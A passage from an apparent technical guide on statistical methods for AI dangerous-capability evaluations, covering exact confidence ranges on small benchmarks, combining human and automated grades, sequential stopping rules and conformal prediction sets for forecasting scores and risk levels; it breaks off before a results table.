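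The variance of the difference is 0.08 − 0.06² = 0.0764, and the variance of the automated grades is 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.0764/100 + 0.1824/2,000), or 5.7 percentage points.

| Grades used | Estimate | 95% range (normal approximation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 automated grades, uncorrected | 24% | 22.1% to 25.9% |
| 100 human grades | 18% | 10.5% to 25.5% |
| Both, combined | 18% | 12.3% to 23.7% |

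Only the combined range lies entirely below a 25% threshold. But all three ranges use the normal approximation, and the correction is based on only eight disagreements. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a version with guaranteed coverage in small samples, which computes a betting range for each of the two averages and combines them. In this example it would run from roughly 5% to 30%, which is wider than the exact range from the 100 human grades alone, 11.0% to 26.9%. If the report must guarantee coverage, an evaluator with so few human grades does better to ignore the automated grader. Combining the grades is more useful when experts have marked several hundred answers and the automated grader rarely disagrees with them.

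An inaccurate automated grader doesn't bias the combined estimate, but it widens the range. If the two graders had disagreed on 30 of the 100 answers, equally often in each direction, the margin would have been about 11 points, worse than the 7.5 points from human grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the automated grades. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 gives the estimate from human grades alone.

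The experts must grade a random sample of the answers. If they grade only the answers that look doubtful, the measured error will not apply to the rest. The evaluator must also finalize the automated grader beforehand. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that training a predictor on the same data later used to correct it makes its errors look too small and the range too narrow. Adjusting a grader's instructions until it agrees with the 100 human grades would have the same effect.

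The large set must also contain distinct tasks, because 2,000 answers to the same 20 tasks are still only 20 draws from the pool.

### Scores without a ceiling

All these guarantees for an average require a score with known limits, such as a pass rate or partial credit between 0 and 1. Hours of expert work saved and dollars of damage have no natural maximum, so their mean cannot have a guaranteed upper limit without further assumptions. Bates and colleagues derive this result from a 1956 theorem by Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage.

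A very rare and very large value can dominate an average without appearing in the test. Suppose a model saves an attacker no time on 999 tasks in 1,000 and 100,000 hours on the remaining one. The mean saving is 100 hours per task, but a test of 20 random tasks will show no saving 98% of the time. Replacing 100,000 with a larger number can raise the mean to any level without changing those results, so no finite upper limit on the mean based on them can be safe.

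The evaluator can get around this by reporting a different quantity. One option is the mean of a score capped in advance, for instance by counting any saving above 40 hours as 40. Another is how often the saving exceeds a fixed amount, which is a pass/fail result that the exact method can handle. Uplift has the same problem if defined as a ratio, which has no maximum, but not if defined as the difference between two success rates, which always lies between −100 and 100 percentage points.

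If the decision depends on the uncapped mean, the evaluator has to assume something about the rare large values. Bates and colleagues give a bound that holds if the standard deviation is at most a known multiple of the mean. The evaluator cannot confirm that assumption from the test data, so it has to be based on outside knowledge of how much harm a single success could do.

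## How wide the range is on a small benchmark and what narrows it

With three successes in 20 tasks, the exact range for the model's success rate spans 35 percentage points. More tasks would narrow it, but developers still use very small tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test of whether a model can predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results collected from seven academics. Even if a model judged all 21 correctly, the exact 95% range for its accuracy would be 84% to 100%.

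### From 10 tasks to 500

| Tasks | None solved: 95% range | None solved: one-sided upper limit | About 15% solved: 95% range | Chance of showing that a 15% model is below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% to 30.8% | 25.9% | 0.3% to 44.5% (1 solved) or 2.5% to 55.6% (2 solved) | 0% |
| 20 | 0% to 16.8% | 13.9% | 3.2% to 37.9% (3 solved) | 18% |
| 50 | 0% to 7.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% to 26.7% (7 solved) | 52% |
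| 100 | 0% to 3.6% | 3.0% | 8.6% to 23.5% (15 solved) | 76% |
| 500 | 0% to 0.7% | 0.6% | 12.0% to 18.4% (75 solved) | over 99% |

At an observed rate of about 15%, the width of the range shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. Using 25 times as many tasks, 500 instead of 20, cuts it from 35 percentage points to 6. When the model solves none of the tasks, the upper limit falls much faster, almost in inverse proportion to the number of tasks.

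The last column, which is for planning, gives the chance that a model with a true rate of 15% will get a one-sided 95% upper limit below the 25% threshold. With ten tasks this can never happen, because even a model that fails all ten has an upper limit of 25.9%. With 20 tasks it happens 18% of the time, so the evaluator in the constructed example was likely to get an inconclusive result even if the model's true rate was well below the threshold. An evaluator can do this calculation before anyone writes a task, and a developer who wants a fair chance of avoiding unnecessary safeguards should insist on it.

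### How far the familiar formula falls short

The normal approximation gives narrower ranges than the exact method, but they miss the true rate too often. To measure how often, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, nominal 95% ranges from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and on smaller tests they contained it even less often. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results thousands of times, also fell short of 95%.

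Those figures are averages over all possible true rates, and the approximation is least accurate near 0% and 100%. With 20 tasks and a true rate of 15%, the approximation's nominal 95% range contains the true rate only 82% of the time. Nearly all the misses understate the danger, because a model that solves one task or none gets a range that ends below 15%. A model exactly on the 25% threshold gets a range entirely below the threshold in 9.1% of tests, instead of the intended 2.5%. With the exact method, this happens in 2.4% of tests.

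Bowyer and colleagues recommend both Wilson's formula and a Bayesian range. The Bayesian range starts from a prior, an assumption about which true rates are plausible before the test. Their prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the true rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f, and the range is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 3 successes out of 20, it runs from 5.4% to 36.3%, slightly narrower than the exact range.

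The Bayesian method had almost perfect coverage in Bowyer and colleagues' main simulation, but this was guaranteed in advance because the simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. True rates for dangerous capabilities may instead be concentrated near zero. If a model's true rate is 0.1%, it will usually solve none of 20 tasks, and the Bayesian range is then 0.12% to 16.1%, which just misses the true rate. Any successes would push the range higher, so coverage at this true rate is zero. The error is on the cautious side and would rarely affect a decision, but it shows that good average coverage across all rates doesn't guarantee good coverage at a particular rate. Bowyer and colleagues also tried true rates that did not match the prior, and found that the Bayesian ranges generally still covered at least as well as the normal approximation.

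### When the model solves nothing

Evaluators often hope for a clean result, with no successes at all. To show with 95% confidence that a success rate is below p, a clean result needs at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

tasks. That makes 299 tasks for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. The approximation from the previous section, 3/n, gives 300 and 3,000.

These are minimum sizes, and a test of the minimum size will often fail to support the claim even when the model's true rate is below the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of solving none of 299 tasks. At 0.1%, the chance is still only 74%. If the model solves one task, the evaluator needs 473 tasks rather than 299 to support the same claim. It is therefore better to plan a larger test that allows for a few successes, and to fix its size beforehand.

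Kaur asks how often a model with a given harm rate would produce a clean result, and calls this the probability of false certification. Kaur's harm rate is the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful output, but the arithmetic is the same for the share of tasks solved.

| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
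| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur reviewed eight published test suites. The smallest, XSTest, has 250 prompts, the widely used AdvBench has 520, and the largest, a version of SafetyBench, has 2,100. Seven of the eight are large enough for a clean result to rule out a 1% rate at the usual standard, but none is large enough to rule out 0.1%. After a clean run on AdvBench, a developer can claim that the rate is at most 0.57%, or about one prompt in 174.

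One harmful output does not always count against a model. In a comparison between harmful output rates of 1% and 0.5%, a single harmful output in 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of about seven, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five on average. However, if the policy depends on whether a model can do something at all, one reproducible success is enough to show that it can.

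Kaur then derives a rate below which clean results stop being useful. The calculation compares two possibilities, that the harm rate is p and that it is half of p. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

For a very small p this stays close to 1, so the result barely changes the odds. Suppose that testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, and that a useful result must at least halve the odds. A clean result can then be useful only if the rate is at least about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons-related category falls below that rate, since nobody has good measurements for those categories.

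The exact boundary depends on choices that a regulator could reasonably make differently. For example, requiring a false-certification probability below 5% moves it to about 1 in 33,000. The number of test items matters far more. A program can grade 100,000 short answers, but writing 100,000 multi-step virology tasks is impractical. With 100 expert-written tasks, the boundary under Kaur's formula is about 1.4%. So for most of the tests that matter in this field, a clean result provides little evidence about a capability that shows up once in several hundred attempts.

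A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide as much evidence as a much larger test. Kaur's example is a red-team campaign that would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would succeed against acceptable models 85% of the time, its failure is very little evidence of safety. These percentages are illustrative. To measure the success rate against dangerous models, the evaluator needs a reference model that definitely has the capability and has to run the campaign against it several times. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, so the estimate will also have a wide range.

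### Bounding one model or comparing two

Showing that a model's harm rate is below a limit takes far fewer prompts than showing that two models differ. Kaur calculated each suite's power, the probability that it will detect a real difference, for two models with harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest to 59.3% for SafetyBench. It was 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts for each model, whereas 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to rule out a 1% rate. Power is higher for more frequent harms, and half of the suites have adequate power when the higher rate is 8%.

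These figures reflect the size of the suites, not their quality, because Kaur assumed the same harm rates for all eight. The suites actually differ in what they test: XSTest measures whether models refuse *safe* requests, and SafetyBench is multiple-choice. Developers commonly offer reassurance by reporting "no significant increase in harmful outputs over the previous model". On a suite with 22.6% power, they would get that result about 77% of the time even if the rate of harmful outputs had doubled.

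The gap is similar at higher rates. An evaluator needs a little over 100 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that a model with a true rate of 15% is below 25%. Showing that it is weaker than another model whose true rate is 25% takes about 200 tasks per model, because both scores are uncertain.

Giving both models the same tasks narrows the range for the difference between their scores. Suppose an older model solves 15 of 100 tasks and a newer one solves 25. If the two sets of tasks were unrelated, the normal approximation would give a 95% range for the difference of −1 to 21 percentage points, which includes zero. Now suppose the tasks were the same, and both models solved 13 of them, only the older model solved 2, and only the newer model solved 12. The range is then 3 to 17 points, because tasks that are easy or hard for both models no longer add to the uncertainty.

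Another option is an exact test for paired results, which uses only the 14 tasks on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur 1.3% of the time. The test doesn't give a range for the size of the difference. Bowyer and colleagues recommend calculating that range with a Bayesian method that allows for the correlation between the two models, because the non-Bayesian methods in their simulations of paired results had poor coverage on small benchmarks.

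Pairing takes little extra work if the evaluator has planned for it. The evaluator needs the older model's result on each task, not just a published average, and those results must come from equally good elicitation. Pairing doesn't narrow the range around either model's own success rate, so it helps when comparing the two models but not when judging one against a fixed threshold.

### New tasks or repeated runs

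Running each task several times usually takes less work than writing new tasks. With N tasks and R runs of each, the variance of the estimated average score for the wider pool is (B + W/R)/N, where B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the W term, so they help most when W is large compared with B.

Suppose the average success rate is 15%, B is 0.10 and W is 0.0275. The model then solves most tasks either nearly always or hardly ever. The table uses the normal approximation, which is good enough to compare designs.

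| Design | Total runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 1 run each | 20 | ±15.6 points |
| 20 tasks, 5 runs each | 100 | ±14.2 points |
| 20 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | ±13.9 points |
| 50 tasks, 2 runs each | 100 | ±9.3 points |
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | ±7.0 points |

Running every task four more times narrows the range by 9%, and no number of extra runs could narrow it by more than 11%. Using the same total of 100 runs to test 100 different tasks once each narrows it by 55%. If the model had a 15% chance of success on every task, B would be zero and repeating a task would narrow the range as much as adding a new one.

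Real tests with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between runs and between questions. Keller and colleagues compared two sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether arguments are logically valid. A group of models averaged about 83% on both. On the penguin set, the models answered each question more consistently from run to run, but their success varied more between questions. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for "Formal Fallacies", and new questions are more useful for "Penguins in a Table".

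A pilot with two or three runs per task is enough for rough estimates of B and W. The best number of runs per task is then about

√((W / B) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run))

With the values above, and a new task that costs 100 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per task is about five. If an expert has to grade every run, each run costs more and the best number falls, often to one.

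Repeated runs also have a drawback, because they turn pass/fail results into partial scores, which require the betting method. In the constructed example, that method's upper limit, averaged over task orders, was 40.1%, compared with 34.4% for the exact method. On a test of 20 tasks, switching methods can easily cancel a 9% gain.

### Stopping early

An evaluator can also save effort by stopping the test once the answer is clear. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat absence as a claim that the success rate is below a stated threshold, and test it with a method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. The method compares the threshold with a lower rate that would clearly be acceptable. For a threshold of 25% and an acceptable rate of 10%, it works as follows:

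1. Start with a ratio of 1 and run the tasks in random order.
2. After each failure, multiply the ratio by 0.90/0.75, or 1.2.
3. After each success, multiply it by 0.10/0.25, or 0.4.
4. If the ratio reaches 20, stop and conclude that the rate is below 25%. If it falls below a lower limit chosen in advance, stop without that conclusion.

This is the betting method with a candidate mean of 25% and a constant stake of 0.8. Ville's inequality therefore applies again, and a model at or above the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing, however often the evaluator checks the results.

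A model that solves nothing passes after 17 tasks. With one success it needs at least 23 tasks, with two 29, and with three 35. In the constructed example, the ratio after 20 tasks is only 1.4, so the evaluator would have to continue, and the model would pass after 15 more failures in a row. An evaluator who had fixed the number of tasks at 29 in advance could have reached the same conclusion with three successes. The other evaluator needs six more tasks because the test also allows stopping early when the results are better.

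On balance the trade is favourable. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test when the capability is absent, though an unlucky sequence can take longer. Stopping early saves only runs and grading. If specialists have to write all 50 tasks before testing starts, stopping after 17 saves none of their time.

An evaluator must not recalculate the ordinary exact limit after every task and stop when it drops below the threshold. A model with a true rate of exactly 25% has a 4.2% chance of failing all of the first 11 tasks, which would be enough to bring the limit below the threshold. The chance that the limit has dropped below the threshold at some point rises to 6.3% by the 18th task and keeps growing with further testing.

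Each claim that a capability is absent could be wrong, so testing several capabilities raises the chance of at least one error. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error probability by the number of claims. With five capabilities, the error probability allowed for each claim falls from 5% to 1%, and the number of clean tasks needed to rule out a 1% rate rises from 299 to 459 per capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a less strict version based on Simes's method. When they applied their tests to published data, they found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

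### Narrower ranges from modelling assumptions

All the methods so far are meant to extract more information from the test while assuming little about how success rates vary. The main alternative is to assume a mathematical form for that variation, so that each result gives more information.

Keller and colleagues do this with generalized linear mixed models, which other fields have used for decades. In the simplest version, the chance that a language model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and question difficulties in the wider population follow a bell curve. For their 22 language models, the generalized accuracy estimates were similar to ordinary averages when the statistical model suited the data, but the ranges were narrower. The method also estimates each question's difficulty, which can expose faulty questions.

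The research group Epoch AI applies a similar idea across whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number for each model. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + exp(−a_b × (C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and a_b controls how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all of these together by Bayesian methods, starting from wide, flat priors for capability and difficulty, and reports a 90% credible interval for each model. A credible interval has the stated probability of containing the true value *if the statistical model and its priors are right*. Barry, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models as the reasons for the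 change.

This kind of index is useful for tracking general progress, but less useful for judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so every other model's interval shows its position relative to those two. Epoch AI also includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 0.1 and 0.9, so a dangerous capability test that most models fail completely would contribute little.

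To predict success over repeated attempts at the same tasks, Tironi and colleagues assume that success rates across tasks follow a mixture of beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They used five runs per task to predict measures of repeated success over 60 attempts. Compared with plugging the raw success rates into the formulas for those measures, the mixture cut the average error from 12.9 to 4.8 percentage points on 30 mathematics tasks, and from 13.7 to 1.4 on 3,600 science questions. Once the evaluator has as many runs as the number of attempts being predicted, direct estimates are more accurate, and Tironi and colleagues recommend them.

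The argument for statistical models is strongest on small benchmarks, where distribution-free methods are least informative. With 20 tasks, an exact range is often too wide to act on, and it seems wasteful to ignore earlier AI models' results on the same tasks, which a statistical model can use. Statistical models can also handle groups of related questions, which the exact method has no simple way to do. A Bayesian analysis also gives the official the probability that the AI model is over the threshold, which is usually what the official wanted to know.

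The argument against fitting a distribution of success rates is that the extra precision comes from the assumptions, which are hardest to check on small tests. With three successes in 20 tasks, many different distributions fit the data about equally well. Rare successes are especially difficult, because the fitted curve mostly reflects the ordinary tasks, while the decision may depend on its extreme end, where there are few or no results.

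Minor technical choices can matter there too. Epoch AI models scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so it replaces a perfect score with 0.999 before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. On ARC-AGI, for example, with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, the formula gives a capability of about 178 for an expected score of 0.999 and about 189 for 0.9999. Other benchmarks in the index will dampen the effect, but no test result can show which replacement value is correct.

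### Testing the assumptions

The most direct check is to hide some of the data, fit the statistical model to the rest, and count how often its ranges contain the hidden results. This takes many checks, because a method whose 95% ranges miss 10% of results has about a 68% chance of missing two or fewer in 20 independent checks.

The hidden results also have to include the variation that the ranges allow for. Tironi and colleagues found that their ranges contained the figure from 80 runs for all 20 models, but those runs used the same 30 problems. Because the ranges also allow for variation in which problems are drawn, they should contain that figure more than 95% of the time. A stricter check would be to predict the results on 30 new problems.

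Another method is to simulate new test results from the fitted statistical model and compare them with the real ones. If the real test has 17 tasks that the language model never solves in five runs and the simulations typically have eight, the assumed distribution is wrong in a way that affects any prediction about repeated attempts. Epoch AI's published convergence standards check whether the computation has found the answer implied by the assumptions, so a badly chosen statistical model can still meet them.

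Models that fit the same data equally well can give different forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's data on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It fitted four shapes of growth, and all four fitted equally well, but their forecasts differed. For the date when models reach tasks of 125 years, the 95% credible interval was June 2031 to October 2033 with linear growth on the scale of the analysis, and July 2028 to March 2032 with quadratic growth. Either interval alone leaves out the uncertainty about which shape is right. An evaluator who has several plausible models should fit them all and report the range from the lowest bound to the highest.

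The choice of prior can also change the decision. In the constructed example, the uniform prior gives a 19% probability that the model's true rate is above 25%. An evaluator who expects low rates might choose a prior with an average of 10%, which has the same effect as adding eight failed tasks to the test. The probability then falls to 4.6%, and the model would pass under a policy that tolerates a 5% risk. The exact one-sided limit is 34.4% with either prior. When safeguards depend on the result, the decision should therefore be based on the exact limit, unless the developer can show evidence as strong as eight failed tasks, such as results from closely comparable models.

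## Computing a prediction set for the next score, model or risk level

To predict the next model's score, or the risk level an expert panel will give it, a developer needs a prediction set rather than a confidence range. Split conformal prediction, the simplest conformal method, uses the errors of earlier forecasts to turn any new forecast into such a set. The forecast can come from a statistical model, a trend line or an expert's guess.

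### From past errors to a prediction set

The method works as follows:

1. Fix a predictor, which is any rule for making forecasts, without using the outcomes of the calibration cases.
2. Choose an error score, a number that grows as the outcome gets further from the forecast. For a benchmark score, this can be the difference in percentage points, ignoring the sign.
3. Compute the error for each of the n calibration cases.
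4. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and let q be the k-th smallest error. If k is larger than n, q is infinite.
5. Make the new forecast. The prediction set contains every outcome whose error would be at most q.

The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. Suppose that the n past errors and the new one are exchangeable, and that no two are equal. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The set contains the true outcome exactly when the new error is among the k smallest of the n + 1, which has probability

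k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The rounding adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, and equal errors can only raise it further. The quality of the forecasts plays no part in the argument. A poor predictor has the same guaranteed coverage as a good one, but its sets are wider.

It is easy to violate step 1 by adjusting the predictor until it fits the calibration cases. This makes the set too narrow, as it does with an automated grader.

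A k-th smallest error exists only if k is at most n. This requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which simplifies to

n ≥ 1/α − 1

The smallest useful calibration set therefore has 9 cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. A developer that tests ten new models a year would need about two years to collect 19 cases and ten years to collect 99, by which time the oldest cases would be of little use for predicting results for the newest models.

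### Forecasting a benchmark score

Suppose a developer has forecast benchmark scores for 19 earlier models and compared each forecast with the actual score. The largest error was 14 percentage points and the second largest was 9. The forecast for the next model is 40%.

For 95% coverage, k = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so q is the largest error and the set runs from 26% to 54%. For 90% coverage, k = 18, so q is the second-largest error and the set runs from 31% to 49%.

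With only 18 past forecasts, k = ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈18.05⌉ = 19. There is no 19th error, so the 95% set is 0% to 100%. The developer can instead base the set on the largest of the 18 errors and report its coverage as 18/19, or 94.7%.

With so few past forecasts, one bad forecast can determine the width of the prediction set. If the largest error had been 30 points instead of 14, the 95% set would have run from 10% to 70%.

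The error score determines the shape of the set. A margin of 14 points either way is reasonable around a forecast of 40%, but around a forecast of 5% it gives 0% to 19%, which is probably too wide. The developer could instead measure errors in log-odds, where a rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a rise from 33% to 50%. If past forecasts were mostly too low, the developer can also keep the sign of each error and set the upper and lower margins separately, with α/2 for each. This roughly doubles the minimum number of past errors needed, to n ≥ 2/α − 1, or 39 for 95% coverage.

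The guarantee holds only if the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, which is doubtful when each model is stronger than the last.

### A set of risk levels

The same method works for risk levels. Suppose an expert panel rates each model Low, Moderate, High or Critical after a full review. Before each review, the developer's staff give a probability for each level based on early test results. These probabilities are the forecast, and the panel's past ratings are the calibration data.

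*CHOIR* (2026), a study of injury severity in car crashes, gives a simple error score for ordered levels. The score of a level is the larger of two probabilities, that the outcome is below that level and that it is above it. For a new model, the calculation might look like this:

| Level | Staff's probability | Chance of a lower level | Chance of a higher level | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
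| Low | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0.95 |
| Moderate | 25% | 5% | 70% | 0.70 |
| High | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.30 |
| Critical | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.80 |

For each past model, the staff compute the score of the level the panel chose. Suppose there are 19 past models, and the two largest scores are 0.72 and 0.85. For 90% coverage, q is 0.72 and the set is {Moderate, High}. For 95% coverage, q is 0.85 and the set is {Moderate, High, Critical}. The coverage level determines whether Critical is in the set here, so the developer should fix it before seeing the scores.

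This score never leaves a gap in the set. Moving from Low to Critical, the chance that the true level is lower rises and the chance that it is higher falls, so the levels that pass are always next to each other. Other scores can produce a set with a gap, such as {Low, High}. *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging* (2022) shows how this can happen when a standard method is used for a disease rating, and introduces a score that prevents it. But the *CHOIR* score can give an empty set, which would happen in the example if q were below 0.30. The developer can avoid this by always including the level with the lowest score, which never reduces coverage.

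A more serious problem is that the 95% coverage is an average over all models. If the panel rates one model in 20 Critical, the sets could miess every Critical model and still have 95% coverage. To guarantee coverage for Critical models, the developer has to calibrate on them separately, by computing q from the past models that the panel rated Critical and using that value to decide whether Critical belongs in the set. For 95% coverage this takes at least 19 past Critical models, so a developer with two or three cannot make the claim.

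The set also predicts what the panel will decide, and a panel that is too lenient will produce sets that are too low.

### An unlucky set of past cases

The coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that once q has been computed from the past errors, the share of future outcomes that the prediction sets will contain is fixed and may be above or below the target.

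This realised coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k if no two errors are equal and the cases are independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) credits the result to a 2012 paper by Vovk. With n = 20 and a 90% target, k is 19 and the distribution is Beta(19, 2). Its mean is 90.5%, but realised coverage is below 90% for 39% of samples of 20 cases and below about 78% for 5% of them.

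The reason is easiest to see by asking when coverage falls below some value c. Call an error small if it is among the smallest share c of all errors that the forecasts could produce. Realised coverage falls below c when at least k of the n past errors happen to be small. The number of small errors follows a binomial distribution, so the probability is

P(X ≥ k), where X is binomial with n trials and success probability c

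The developer can use this formula to get a stronger guarantee than 90% coverage on average: 95% confidence that this particular calibration set gives at least 90% coverage. To do so, the developer chooses a larger k, the smallest for which P(X ≥ k) is at most 5% when c is 90%.

| Past cases | Error used for 90% coverage on average | Coverage in the worst 5% of draws | Error used for 95% confidence in 90% coverage |
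|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | largest | below 72% | impossible |
| 20 | 2nd largest | below 78% | impossible |
| 29 | 3rd largest | below 80% | largest |
| 50 | 5th largest | below 83% | 2nd largest |
| 100 | 10th largest | below 85% | 5th largest |
| 500 | 50th largest | below 88% | 39th largest |

The stronger guarantee is possible only if (1 − α)^n is at most 5%. That takes 29 cases for 90% coverage, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. Ruling out a 1% success rate also takes 299 tasks with no successes, because the calculation is the same.

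With 19 past forecasts, the developer in the benchmark example can be 95% confident only that the set from 26% to 54% has at least 85% coverage. The report should give this 85% lower bound alongside the 95% average.

Averaging over many calibration sets can hide this variation. Yang (2026), in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, randomly split 500 GPT-4o-mini answers 50 times into 200 for calibration and 300 for testing. Mean coverage was within 1.4 percentage points of the target. But in theory, one in 20 calibration sets of 200 answers would still give coverage below about 86% when the target is 90%.

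### Limiting the expected loss

Coverage counts every miss equally, although a verdict three levels above the set is worse than a verdict one level above it. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to misses of different severity. The evaluator gives each possible miss a loss between 0 and 1, and the method keeps the expected loss at or below α.

The method needs a setting, λ, that makes the sets larger as it increases, and a loss that never rises when a set grows. The evaluator picks the smallest λ for which

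(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on past case i. The extra 1 stands for the new case, whose loss is unknown but cannot exceed 1.

To see why this works, suppose the evaluator already knew the new case's loss and chose the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases was at most α. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss would be at most α. Counting the unknown loss as 1 cannot lower λ, so it cannot shrink the set or raise the loss. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the procedure is identical to split conformal prediction if every miss has a loss of 1. The minimum number of cases is also the same.

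Suppose the developer has 39 past verdicts and sets α at 5%. The loss is one third for each level by which the panel's verdict exceeds the highest level in the set, and zero otherwise. Under the formula, the total past loss can be at most 0.05 × 40 − 1 = 1, which allows three verdicts one level above the set or one verdict three levels above it. If every such miss had a loss of 1, only one would be allowed, whatever its size.

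However, this guarantee is harder to interpret, because an expected loss of 5% can mean that the verdict is one level above the set 15% of the time. If missing a Critical model is unacceptable no matter how close the set came, the developer should give that miss a loss of 1.

A loss that also counts the burden of unnecessary safeguards can rise as the set grows, so the original proof doesn't cover it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to such losses if the procedure is stable, which roughly means that adding one case hardly changes the result.

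The expected loss, like coverage, is an average over calibration sets. The evaluator can get a limit that holds with a stated confidence by using the betting method's upper limit on the average loss, adjusted for the search over values of λ.

### Forecasts from smaller training runs

Developers often use small training runs to predict the result of a large one. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) fit a formula that predicts a model's loss (here, a measure of its error on unseen data) from the model's size, the number of distinct training examples and the total number of examples seen.

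The bootstrap gives ranges that are too narrow for predicting a new result. Refitting the formula to resampled runs shows how uncertain the fitted curve is, but not how far a new result may fall from the curve. The range also keeps shrinking as the number of runs grows, even if the formula has the wrong shape.

Their conformal method gets its errors from practice forecasts. They sort the runs by the variable of interest, such as computing power, fit the formula to the lowest 40%, and predict the rest. Then they raise the cutoff by 5 percentage points and repeat until it passes 85%. The errors come from predicting larger runs from smaller ones, as the real forecast does. A developer forecasting benchmark scores should likewise predict each past model's score only from the models before it.

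Bryant and Liu measure errors on a logarithmic scale and treat high and low errors separately, so their 90% band can extend further on one side than the other. They plot these bands for several datasets, including one with seven held-out language models that used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much computing power as the runs used for the fit. The plots show where the held-out results fall, but Bryant and Liu don't report how often the bands contain them.

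The exact guarantee does not apply to these bands, because the same run appears in the calibration data several times. For every 100 runs, the procedure produces about 375 errors from only 60 runs, and the largest runs contribute ten errors each. Errors from the same run are not independent, so the effective calibration set is much smaller than the number of errors suggests. A forecast of loss also does not determine what the model will score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

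*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) directly predicts a model's score on a benchmark that nobody has run on it, using the scores that are available. It calibrates 80% intervals by leaving out one benchmark at a time. On 23 benchmarks, the intervals narrowed as the number of known scores on the benchmark rose from 5 to 20. A developer could use this approach to decide which expensive tests to run first if forecasts for those tests are about as accurate as forecasts for ordinary benchmarks, which is a big assumption for a test that most models fail completely.

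### When no listed answer is correct

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses conformal prediction to certify the answers of AI systems. Each system answers every question ten times, and a program groups matching answers and ranks the groups by frequency. The error score is the rank of the correct answer. If q is 2, for example, the prediction set for a new question contains the two most frequent answers.

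The results for GPT-4.1, with a 90% target, were as follows:

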